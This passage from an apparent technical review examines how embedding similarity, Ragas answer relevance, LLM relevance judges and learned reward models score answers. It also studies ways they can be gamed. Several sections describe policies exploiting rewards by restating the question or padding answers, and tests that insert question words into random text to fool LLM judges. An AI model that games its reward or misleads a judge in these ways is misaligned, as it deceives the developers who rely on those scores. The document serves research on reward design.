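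Two films with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first number by 3 in every film's embedding and divide it by 3 in every user's, all the dot products between users and films stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the films' embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Nothing in the training favored one version over the other. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found an equally valid version in which every item had zero similarity to every other item.

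Their proof covers linear models with one common type of regularization (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small). Another type gives unique values. They expect similar or worse trouble in deep networks but didn't prove it. Their main remedy is to train the model on cosine similarity. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that nearly all the best retrieval models use unit vectors, for which the dot product and the cosine are the same. The objection therefore applies less to those models than to embeddings from a model that never learned to compare texts by angle.

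A more practical problem is that each embedding model has its own similarity scale. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, gave six common models the same 1,379 sentence pairs. All six ranked the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. Yet one model scored 17.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher and another scored 84.5% of them that high, while people rated 24.5% that highly. A score of 0.8 meant "very similar" or "barely related", depending on the model.

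Trained models tend to crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have fairly high cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether anisotropy makes cosine similarity unreliable for a particular model.

The scale of a reward matters because of the drift penalty. If a developer switches to an embedding model whose scores are spread twice as widely, every gap between answers doubles, which has the same effect as halving β. Tacheny calibrates each model by fitting a non-decreasing curve that converts its similarities to human ratings. Calibration reduced the average error to between 0.01 and 0.04 for every model. However, such a curve can't reverse the order of two answers. If a restated question outscored the correct answer before calibration, the correct answer can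 at best tie with it afterward.

### The limit set by the number of dimensions

Weller and colleagues asked a more basic question: can embeddings of a fixed size represent every judgment of relevance that someone might want to make? Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and for every possible choice of *k* documents there must be some question that ranks exactly those *k* on top. Suppose also that they must lead the rest by at least 2γ in similarity. Each choice then needs its own question embedding, and any two of these must be at least 2γ apart. Only so many fit in *d* dimensions, where *d* is how many numbers an embedding has, so

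number of possible choices ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*.

With γ at 0.1, a million documents and *k* = 10, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions. With *k* = 1,000, they need at least 3,296, which is close to the roughly 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings used in research. Real models would need far more than these minimums because they also have to learn from text.

To see whether this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues wrote a very easy test. The documents list things that people like, and each question asks who likes a certain thing, with two correct documents per question. In a collection of 50,000 documents, the embedding models struggled to include even 20% of the correct ones in their first 100 results. With only 46 documents, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the first two places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and questions together,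 made no mistakes.

The dimension limit can't fully explain why the models failed the small test. By the formula, 46 documents and pairs of correct answers require only three dimensions, and the researchers found working embeddings with 12 dimensions when they optimized the numbers directly. The models they tested had at least 1,024. The models probably failed because they had not learned to keep every item of a long list distinct in one embedding.

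That weakness matters more for a reward than the limit itself does. A reward only compares a handful of answers to one question, so it doesn't need to produce every possible subset of a huge collection. But its score must reflect one important sentence in a long answer, and the lists of likes suggest that embeddings lose such details.

### What embeddings do well

Most of these tests look for failures, but embeddings became popular for good reasons, including how little compute they need. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) explains that a search system can search billions of passages quickly if they are embedded in advance. Training benefits less because every answer is new, but the question and the reference need embedding only once. Each answer then takes one run of a model that may be a thousand times smaller than a large language model.

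Embeddings also tolerate paraphrase. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in their small test with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's performance fell by 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's by 39%. Adeola's unmodified model was almost always misled by an altered fact, but when given one text with the same content in a different style and another with different content, it ranked the first higher 99.9% of the time.

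Embedding similarity usually matches human judgments better than word-matching scores do. In *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025), embedding similarity to a reference review correlated at 0.38 with human scores, compared with 0.22 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. For teachers' comments on student essays, *SEFORA* (2026) reports correlations below 0.3 for small embedding models, and 0.67 for a larger OpenAI model when each comment was introduced with a short description of what kind of text it was. The researchers still considered 0.67 too low for reliable evaluation.

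Embedding models also perform well in search. Fayyaz and colleagues report that the best embedding model they compared put 75% of the relevant passages in its first ten results, from a collection of 2.7 million. On the unedited documents in the newest negation test, Qwen3 and Jina covered more of the needed information than BM25 did. Their coverage fell more than BM25's once the contradictory documents were added, but many systems rely on embedding models because they perform well under ordinary conditions.

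Similarity scores also vary by degree, so unlike yes/no labels, they can still be used to rank the closest of several off-topic answers highest. This and the good results on telling subjects apart make embeddings a plausible way to enforce a minimum level of topicality, but the case for rewarding ever higher similarity is much weaker.

### Turning the answer back into a question

One widely used metric tries to fix question similarity by comparing questions with questions. It comes from Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, call it answer relevance, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists it. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then compares each of these with the question that was really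 asked, and the score is the average:

answer relevance = (1/*N*) × [cos(*g*₁, *q*) + … + cos(*g*_N, *q*)],

where *q* is the embedding of the original question and *g*₁ to *g*_N are those of the generated ones. The documentation for version 0.3.9, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, sets *N* to 3 by default.

Its example is a question about where France is and what its capital is. Given the incomplete answer "France is in western Europe", a language model would write questions about only the country's location. These match just half of the original question, so the score drops.

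This stops a correct answer from losing marks for being worded as an answer. If the language model turns "Yes, goldfish do grow" back into "Do goldfish grow?", answer B's score in the three-number example rises from 0.64 to 1. It also penalizes rambling more, since the care guide in D would probably lead to questions about looking after goldfish.

The false answer C benefits as much as B, because "No, goldfish do not grow" leads back to the same question. According to the Ragas documentation, the metric works "without evaluating factual accuracy". In another of its examples, an answer giving January 15, 1967 as the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. An answer with the wrong year would presumably lead to the same generated questions and get about the same score.

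The restatement in A may also go unpenalized, since the easiest question to generate from it is the one it contains. Ragas has a partial defense against this. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a separate implementation of the same method, sets the score to 0 if the language model flags the answer as noncommittal every time. That might catch A, but it would also give zero to an honest "I don't know", and perhaps to a clarifying question such as "For what kind of fish, and how many?", so a confident false answer would score higher than both.

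Answer E has the opposite problem. The original method gives the language model only the answer, so the model may generate a question about whether "these pets" get bigger, with no mention of goldfish.

The evidence for the metric is modest. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write a question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages and answer it twice, once normally and once with instructions to be incomplete. Ragas matched human annotators' choice of the more relevant answer 78% of the time. When ChatGPT scored the answers from 0 to 10, its scores matched the annotators' choice 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The comparison is weak evidence about today's LLM judges, and the test included no deliberately false answers or restatements. Later in 2023, *ARES*, which introduced a rival system, reported that the system's specially trained judges beat Ragas on answer relevance by an average of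 14.4 percentage points.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from Ragas and three other toolkits with human scores on 96 business questions. The human scale ranked an unnecessary "I don't know" above a false answer, whereas a rule against noncommittal answers reverses that order. For fifteen of the questions, "I don't know" was the right response because the company's documents didn't contain the answer.

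Brabant also warns that a metric can correlate well with human scores without measuring the quality of answers. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so a metric that measured only how easy a question is would look accurate when tested on a single system. Used as a reward, it would give every answer to the same question the same score, and the policy would learn nothing. A developer checking a similarity score should therefore compare several answers to each question, including a false one and a restatement.

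## Using a language model as the relevance judge

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a relevance label. It processes the question and the text together, so it is more likely than an embedding comparison to detect that an answer only repeats the question or gets the facts backwards. Search researchers have used LLM judges in place of human assessors since about 2023, but they still disagree about whether this is a good idea. The dispute matters for rewards because a developer who prompts a model to score a policy's answers uses the same method.

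### From prompt to grade

With the simplest prompt, researchers give the model a grading scale, the question and the text, and ask for one number. They often reuse the Deep Learning track's four grades. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) reprints part of a widely used prompt of this kind, which also includes an instruction to give a 0 if no other grade fits.

A longer prompt can include instructions to explain the reasoning before grading, or divide the task into parts. In one version, the model considers what the searcher probably wants, scores how well the text matches that and how trustworthy the page is, and then gives an overall grade.

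A judge can also compare two texts and pick the better one. The choice sometimes depends on which text comes first, so researchers run each comparison in both orders. If the judge picks a different text the second time, researchers can count the pair as a tie.

The model assigns each label a probability, which researchers read as its confidence. A probability of 99% on grade 2 suggests more confidence in that grade than a probability of 60%.

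### The case for LLM judges

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*, described an LLM judge developed at Microsoft's search engine Bing. They took a small sample of feedback from real searchers and looked for the model and prompt whose labels best matched it. The resulting labels were about as good as those of TREC assessors and much better than those of crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks. On this view, an assessor who labels strangers' questions is also only a substitute for the searcher, so there is little reason to insist on a person if a model predicts searchers' opinions equally well. But Thomas and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt could change how well it worked, so developers should retest a prompt after every edit.

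LLM judges are also inexpensive. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) labeled 4,222 passages for $29.49 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and $2.63 with Meta's Llama 3 70B, at mid-2024 prices. They also point out that an LLM can grade each text separately, whereas a person may become stricter after reading a particularly good one.

Bing didn't release reusable software for its method, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt it as an open-source tool using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on five years of Deep Learning questions. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, report its agreement with the assessors for each year. Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking of the submitted systems and the assessors' was 0.85 to 0.95 using mean average precision, and 0.77 to 0.87 using a measure based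 only on the first relevant passage. Kappa on yes/no labels was 0.42 to 0.50. This is higher than the agreement between the original labels and those of people who relabeled the 2019 questions, though the relabeling left out many easy cases.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared UMBRELA with human assessors in a live evaluation, the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, which had 77 submissions from 19 teams. The two sets of labels produced closely matching rankings of the systems. Combining the model's labels with human work, for example by having assessors edit them, added little. UMBRELA also labeled 301 topics, compared with 27 labeled entirely by hand, which is an advantage because a ranking becomes more reliable as the number of topics grows.

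People graded more strictly than UMBRELA, however. On the 27 topics, they gave the lowest grade to 52% of passages, while UMBRELA gave it to 32%. The gap was smaller for the top two grades, which people gave to 26% of passages and UMBRELA to 33%. UMBRELA was therefore more lenient mostly because it called passages "Related" when people saw nothing relevant in them.

### The case against

Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the TREC 2024 study, also wrote a paper called *Don't use LLMs to make relevance judgments*. Meng and colleagues quote its central argument, that a program labeling texts for relevance does the same work as a search engine, since both only predict relevance. If so, scoring a search system against LLM labels only compares its predictions with another program's predictions.

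Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, add that the judge's labels limit how high a system can score. A system loses marks for finding a good passage if the judge doesn't recognize it as good. Human labels also set a limit, but people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the systems being tested.

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz raised the related objection that evaluation becomes circular when similar models produce both the rankings and the labels. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes how Clarke and Dietz built a set of search results by following the steps that had produced the TREC 2024 track's automatic labels. Those results consistently scored higher under the automatic labels than under human ones.

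Meng and colleagues measured circularity by using eight rerankers as judges. Each judge scored nine systems, which were the word-counting formula BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the rerankers. Every judge tended to give its highest scores to its own reranker and others from the same family. For example, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each ranked itself first and the other second. The experiment is an extreme case because each judge was the same model as one of the rerankers it scored. Yu and colleagues cite other work that found no general bias among LLM judges toward text written by language models.

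Even judges with no stake in the result may share the same mistakes. Maik Fröbe and colleagues reported at the SIGIR 2025 search conference that LLM assessors agree with one another more than they agree with people. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same with newer models. The study used 812 pairs, each made up of a search query and a Brazilian legal document. Up to four experts graded each pair from 0 to 2. DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and a Brazilian model called sabiazinho-4 then graded the same pairs, each with two prompts.

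Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.55 to 0.73 between experts and 0.63 to 0.91 between LLM judges, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between an expert and an LLM judge. The 0.91 comes from comparing gpt-5-mini with itself under a different prompt. Even so, these results suggest that agreement among several models doesn't confirm that they are right.

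### Why a good ranking can come from bad labels

Much of the dispute is about what a close match between system rankings proves. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of relevant passages and also 30% of irrelevant ones. System X returns 60% relevant passages and system Y returns 50%. The judge would score them 0.66 and 0.60, so X would still rank higher. But in a pool where 30% of the passages are relevant, 44% of the judge's "relevant" labels would be wrong.

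The Brazilian results show that the judge with the more accurate labels doesn't always produce the more accurate ranking. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek's grades differed from the experts' average by 0.46 points and gpt-5-mini's by 0.60. Fernandes and colleagues also used each model's labels to rank 15 search systems by nDCG@10, and gpt-5-mini's ranking was closer to the one based on the experts' combined labels, with a tau of 0.92 compared with 0.81 for DeepSeek. gpt-5-mini may not actually be better at ranking, because the difference amounts to about six of the 105 pairs of systems, and eight of the systems were versions of BM25. Still, the results mean that a tau of 0.92 isn't enough to show that a judge's individual labels are accurate.

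The match is also weaker among the best systems, where it would be most useful. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 when researchers compared only the 20 best systems. A developer choosing between strong systems might get little help from such a judge.

The most worrying result for rewards is that correlations in the TREC 2024 study were lower when it compared systems on individual topics, as Fernandes and Pereira (2026) note in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*. Training typically compares several answers to the same question, which is closer to ranking systems on one topic than to ranking their averages over many. Errors that cancel out over 301 topics still affect which answer the policy learns from for each topic.

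People aren't the better choice in every case, though. On the Brazilian documents, rankings from two of the four experts had a tau of only 0.54 with the ranking from the combined labels, lower than for any LLM judge, although those two experts had skipped around a tenth of the pairs. A developer who can afford only one assessor per question may get a steadier ranking from a model. But evidence that a model's judgments can serve as a reward has to come from the labels themselves, not the rankings.

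### Question words in random text

Alaofi and colleagues looked for mistakes that overall agreement would hide. They tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI on the 4,222 passages from 129 Deep Learning questions. They gave each model three prompts: a basic one with only the scale, one that asked for an explanation, and one based on Bing's. The models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history, but the tests are easy to repeat.

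The better models agreed with assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier research, but most of them labeled too many passages relevant. Assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant. With the basic prompt, Cohere's Command-R+ labeled 84% relevant, but only 39% of those matched the assessors' judgments, compared with 98% of the passages it rejected. GPT-4o labeled 32% relevant, close to the assessors' rate, and 69% of those matched their judgments.

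The passages that models wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the question's words than those they correctly rejected. To see whether these words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues added the question's words to texts that should have scored 0. Some of these texts were 100 words picked at random from a collection of American English. Others were real passages that both the assessors and the model under test had rejected, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted the question either whole or as scattered words.

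With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the random texts that contained the whole question. The other two prompts were less vulnerable. GPT-4 overrated real passages containing the question more often, but usually gave them only a grade of 1. This is a less serious error than giving random words the top grade, because a passage that contains the question is arguably "related" to it.

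GPT-4o was the most resistant, especially on the random texts. Across the 27 combinations, those that agreed more with assessors tended to make fewer such errors (a correlation of −0.68), but the basic prompt was more vulnerable than its agreement suggested. Choosing a prompt by kappa alone could therefore lead to one that rewards repeating the question.

### Overrating by small open models

Yu and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 3). They used the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning questions and versions of the UMBRELA prompt. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most errors were moderate, with irrelevant passages getting a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

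Asking for a yes or no lowered overrating to between 19% and 45%. Asking for four grades and then applying TREC's cutoff lowered it further, so a developer who needs a yes/no label from a model like these should probably still ask for all four grades.

The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. On the 2019 questions, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. The largest such gap for any model was about 0.04, in Llama's results for 2020. A developer who had people check only the low-confidence labels would miss most of these models' mistakes.

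To separate meaning from wording, Yu and colleagues put one extra sentence at the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected. Their printed example uses the question "do goldfish grow":

- One sentence answered the question without using its words, by saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives.
- One mentioned the words "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping.
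- One was the question itself.

Most models gave a 1 or a 2 to passages with the answer and hardly ever a 3. Yu and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognize relevance, but that seems true only of the 1s. Under the track's definitions, an answer at the top of an otherwise irrelevant passage deserves a 2, because other material surrounds it.

The other two insertions caused worse errors. Qwen gave most passages with the listed words a 0, but Gemma graded them about as highly as passages with the answer. When the inserted sentence was the question itself, Gemma gave most passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected. If Gemma's grades were the reward, goldfish answer A could well score high for restating the question, and answer E might score lower despite being correct.

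Passage length also affected the grades. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten or expand passages and kept only the versions that it judged to have the same meaning. Shortening a passage consistently lowered its grade. Expanding one tended to raise a low grade but could lower the grade of a highly relevant passage. A reward with this bias would push a policy to pad weak answers. Embedding models have shown the opposite bias, toward short passages.

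### What newer and larger models get right

The Brazilian study is more recent, although it did not repeat the test with inserted words. Its experts unanimously judged 360 of the pairs irrelevant. DeepSeek gave the lowest grade to about 76% of these, while gpt-5-mini gave it to only 51% to 53%. Where the experts unanimously found a document relevant, gpt-5-mini's judgments agreed with theirs about 85% of the time. If gpt-5-mini's grades had been used as a reward, they would often have given partial credit for text that every expert considered off-topic.

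These results may not generalize far, because the documents were specialized and in Portuguese, the models were given only their main text, and gpt-5-mini is a small model from August 2025. But the experts' labels were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Yu and colleagues warn that models may have memorized labels from the much older Deep Learning collections, which would inflate their measured agreement with assessors.

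LLM judges can also be too strict. Saha and colleagues tested them on 120 questions about Wikipedia articles in which assessors had highlighted the relevant parts. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected 78% to 90% of the irrelevant articles but labeled only 57% to 72% of the relevant ones as relevant. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled at least 90% of the relevant articles but also accepted more than half of the irrelevant ones. Subtracting the same amount from every LLM judge's score would therefore make some judges less accurate.

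Saha and colleagues also had models highlight the relevant parts, to check whether their correct judgments were based on the right text. GPT-4.1-mini highlighted 67% to 84% of the text that the assessors had marked, and 53% to 62% of what it highlighted matched their markings. The models did worse when the relevant text was in several places. Llama's highlights also tended to be less accurate when only a small part of a long article was relevant, which is a concern for buried answers like the one in the goldfish care guide.

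They found only a weak correlation (0.26 to 0.28) between Llama's acceptance of irrelevant articles and how well those articles matched the question's words, and concluded that this went against Alaofi and colleagues' result. But these articles had all ranked among the first 100 search results, so most of them probably already contained the question's words. Inserting the words into a text tests their effect more directly.

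### Telling the judge what the asker wants

One remedy is to give the judge a description and a narrative of the information need, as TREC does for its assessors. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, had language models write these and tested four open models as judges. For the 2019 Deep Learning passages, the judges marked 71% as relevant when given only the question and 60% when also given the description and narrative, while assessors had marked 44%. For 2020, the judges' share fell from 63% to 51%, while assessors had marked 32%. The description and narrative therefore removed about two-fifths of the excess in each year.

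Agreement among the four judges rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 questions and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 ones. Models can share mistakes, so it matters more whether their agreement with human assessors also rose. The next table gives kappa between the assessors and gpt-oss-120b, the largest OpenAI model in the study. Robust 2004 is an older TREC collection whose topics have narratives written by people.

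| What the judge reads | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | Robust 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original topic | 0.41 (question only) | 0.39 (question only) | 0.56 (with human narrative) |
| A need written from the question alone | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| A need written from the question, one relevant text and one irrelevant text | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

A model that saw only the question had to guess what the asker wanted, and guessing did little or nothing to improve its agreement with human judgments. Adding two labeled examples made a written description of the asker's need much more useful. Part of this gain may come from the model picking up the habits of the assessors who labeled the examples, which is acceptable if the developer trusts them.

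The human narratives gave the best results by a wide margin on the one collection that had them. They are also practical for training, because a developer needs only one per question, however many answers the policy writes. The evidence that narratives help is stronger for language model judges than for human assessors, for whom the benefit was hard to establish.

### Reasoning and separate criteria

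Asking for an explanation first is the cheapest change to make. The accuracy figures from Alaofi and colleagues, for yes/no labels, allow a comparison of their three prompts:

| Model | Scale only | Explanation first | Separate scores for match and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 75% | 59% |
| Command-R+ | 49% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 69% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 78% | 70% |
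| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 78% |

The explanation helped every model except the best one. Fernandes and colleagues found that it hardly changed the newer models' average error (at most 0.02 points), though it improved the nDCG@10 rankings of two of the three models. The explanation's benefit for individual labels may be disappearing as models improve.

Four of the five models were less accurate when the prompt asked for separate scores. That prompt also differed in other ways, such as telling the model to imagine writing a report, so the separate scores may not have caused the drop. Rahmani and colleagues describe more thorough versions of separate scoring in a competition that produced 42 sets of automatic labels. Some entrants split relevance into exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, and others trained a small classifier to combine several such scores.

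For a reward, separate criteria are worth having even if they don't improve the overall grade, because they let a developer see which criterion a policy has learned to exploit. (Rewards built from such checklists are known as rubric rewards.)

### Comparing two answers at a time

Yu and colleagues also asked their four small models to choose between two passages of different quality, showing each pair in both orders. When a model picked the same passage both times, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, which is impressive given how poorly the same models graded passages. But in 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed when the passages switched places. This happened in nearly a third of comparisons even between the best passages and ones that assessors had rejected.

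Swapping the order is a much better test of these models' reliability than their confidence is. In about three-quarters of the ties, confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, although the two judgments contradicted each other. A developer could reward only the comparisons that give the same result in both orders, but would learn nothing from the rest.

Comparisons also take more judgments. Eight answers to a question make 28 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 56 judgments, while grading each answer once takes eight. A comparison always produces a winner or a tie, even if both answers are off the subject, so it can help rank answers that have met a minimum standard but can't enforce that standard.

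### Using a reranker as the judge

If relevance judging is just another form of relevance prediction, as Soboroff argues, a developer could use an existing reranker as the judge. Meng and colleagues tested this with three families of rerankers. Those based on Rank1, which reasons before it answers "true" or "false", did best overall. Across the five years of Deep Learning questions, the 7-billion-parameter version's agreement with assessors, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.48, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for UMBRELA. In 40% to 50% of all comparisons, a reranker matched or beat UMBRELA, even though UMBRELA runs on GPT-4o.

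Larger rerankers didn't reliably produce better labels. In most cases, the 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1 agreed with assessors better than the 14- and 32-billion versions did. A smaller reranker may therefore be enough, which matters in training because the judge has to score every new answer.

Fernandes and Pereira tested another inexpensive option, Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities without writing any text. Its developer says it costs up to a hundred times less to run than the leading language models. On two Brazilian collections with expert labels, Jev gave the same grade as the experts for 55% and 65% of the pairs, and the resulting system rankings had a tau of 0.90 to 0.93. As in other tests, the rankings were good but the individual labels were unreliable.

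The distribution of a reranker's scores also affects how useful it is for training. Most of Rank1's scores are very close to 0 or 1, so the exact cutoff for turning them into yes/no labels hardly matters. RankLLaMA's scores are more spread out, but the best cutoff for one of its models moved from about 5 on the 2022 questions to about 0 on the 2023 ones. Rank1 is therefore better suited to checking whether an answer meets a minimum standard than to rewarding small differences between acceptable answers.

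## Testing whether a learned reward model reads the question

A reward model learns what makes an answer good from people's choices, without the instructions about relevance that an LLM judge gets in its prompt. Ordinary preference data does little to teach it that people dislike answers to the wrong question, because both answers in a pair were usually written for the same question.

### Why preference data may not teach relevance

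Suppose people prefer the answer "Yes, goldfish do grow" to "Many people wonder: do goldfish grow?" A reward model can get this pair right by learning to prefer statements to questions, whatever the person asked. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example, in which the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, so a model that just picks the answer with more words will be right 80% of the time. In the 700,000 pairs used for training in the paper, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time.

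The standard training method doesn't prevent this, because it only widens the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that nearly every pair has different answers from the other pairs, so a model can widen all the gaps without using the questions. It would need the questions only if the same two answers also appeared under another question with the opposite label.

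The prompt-independent reward is the part of a score that stays the same whatever the question. Some of it is legitimate, because Answer C is false and garbled text is bad under any question. It becomes a problem when it outweighs a poor match between question and answer, because a policy can then raise its score by writing longer or smoother text instead of addressing the question.

### Swapping the question

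The basic test is to score an answer paired with its own question, then with an unrelated one, and see how far the score drops. If "Yes, goldfish do grow" scores 3.0 with "do goldfish grow" and 2.9 with "what is the capital of Peru", the model is barely using the question.

A large drop is harder to interpret. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that preference training doesn't determine how scores compare across questions. A model can add any constant to every score for one question without changing its training loss. If it happens to score all answers to the Peru question 2 points lower, the goldfish answer will drop by 2 points for reasons unrelated to relevance.

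Their measurements suggest this matters in practice. On one dataset, 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores was between questions, although average human ratings hardly differed from one question to the next. Much of the pattern remained when the researchers replaced every question with the same generic instruction, so some of it must come from the answers rather than from constants.

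Using two questions and both of their answers removes the problem. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* under question *x*, then

match effect = *r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *r*(*x*₂, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*₁, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*₂, *y*₁).

In the match effect, each question and each answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything the model adds for a question alone or an answer alone cancels. Suppose the goldfish answer scores 3.0 under the goldfish question and 1.0 under the Peru question, while "The capital is Lima" scores 3.2 and 1.2 under the same two questions. Both answers score 2 points lower under the Peru question. The match effect is therefore 3.0 + 1.2 − 3.2 − 1.0 = 0, which means the model's scores don't depend on whether the answer fits the question.

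Mao and colleagues similarly avoided the constants by measuring the gap between two answers under the same question. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, on two datasets used to train it. When they replaced each question with a random one, the gaps stayed centered on their original values. So on average, the preferred answer kept its lead even when neither answer addressed the question. Part of that lead may be deserved, for instance if the rejected answer was abusive. The model may also have partly memorized which answers won.

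The test's difficulty depends on the replacement question. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) introduced an early version that swaps in a similar question instead of a random one, and found that reward models did much worse than people. But if the new question is too similar, the original answer can still be correct. For example, Answer E, "Yes, these pets get bigger with age", is also a good answer to "do hamsters grow". Whoever runs the test therefore has to check that each answer is wrong for its new question.

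Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replace the original question with random questions, the most similar ones in the dataset, ones of about the same length, and related requests for something else. They also try paraphrases, which should hardly change the score. Finally, they score one polite stock reply under every question, so any difference in score must come from the questions.

A bigger drop doesn't always mean a better reward model. In the same study, the model that penalized wrong questions most was not the best of the nine at picking out helpful answers from a pool covering many questions. Some details of a question also shouldn't affect the score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test that changed only a demographic detail of the prompt and kept the answer identical. The reward model, from the widely used Skywork series, scored the answer systematically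 higher in the "white" and "male" versions.

Answers written for the "white" version of the prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" version, while answers written for the "black" version scored only 0.153 higher under their own. Training that compares answers to the same prompt ignores a constant bonus for one version, but the difference of 0.178 is a match effect, which rewards the policy for writing different answers for different groups.

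### Removing the question from math problems

Another way to test a reward model is to delete the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried this with reward models that estimate whether a math solution is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The researchers then repeated the selection with the problem removed, and again with a different problem in its place. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four math benchmarks.

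| Reward model | One solution, no selection | Own problem | Problem removed | Another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores the outcome, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The reward models still produced most of the improvement when they were not given the problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models score solutions mainly on coherence, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume.

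The last column suggests that the Llama models do use the problem, because giving them the wrong one eliminated the whole benefit of selection. In a separate test with the Skywork model, altering the numbers in a problem changed the scores more than removing the problem did. So these models compare the solution with the problem when they have one. They can work without it because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, and because all the candidates were attempts at the same problem.

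Removing the question is a poor substitute for swapping it, because a reward model that isn't given the question would rate a flawless answer to the wrong question as good.

### Training with answers to other questions

If preference data lacks answers to the wrong question, researchers can add some from elsewhere in the dataset. Liu and colleagues did this by combining each question's two answers with four answers from two other questions chosen at random. The six answers make 15 pairs, including the original. Eight of the new pairs match an answer written for the question with a borrowed one, and the borrowed answer is always labeled as worse. The other six contain two borrowed answers and are labeled as ties.

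Many of the new pairs were too easy to teach the model anything, so the researchers ran the plain reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This gave them 2.4 million pairs in all.

This training raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a policy, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, which suggests that the plain model had been rewarding length. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes training on random answers from other prompts as effective.

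The labels are crude, though, because they rest on the assumption that every answer written for a question is at least acceptable, even the ones people rejected. If the question asks for something dangerous, the label ranks a harmful answer above a correct refusal borrowed from another question, such as "I can't help with that".

### Estimating the prompt-independent part

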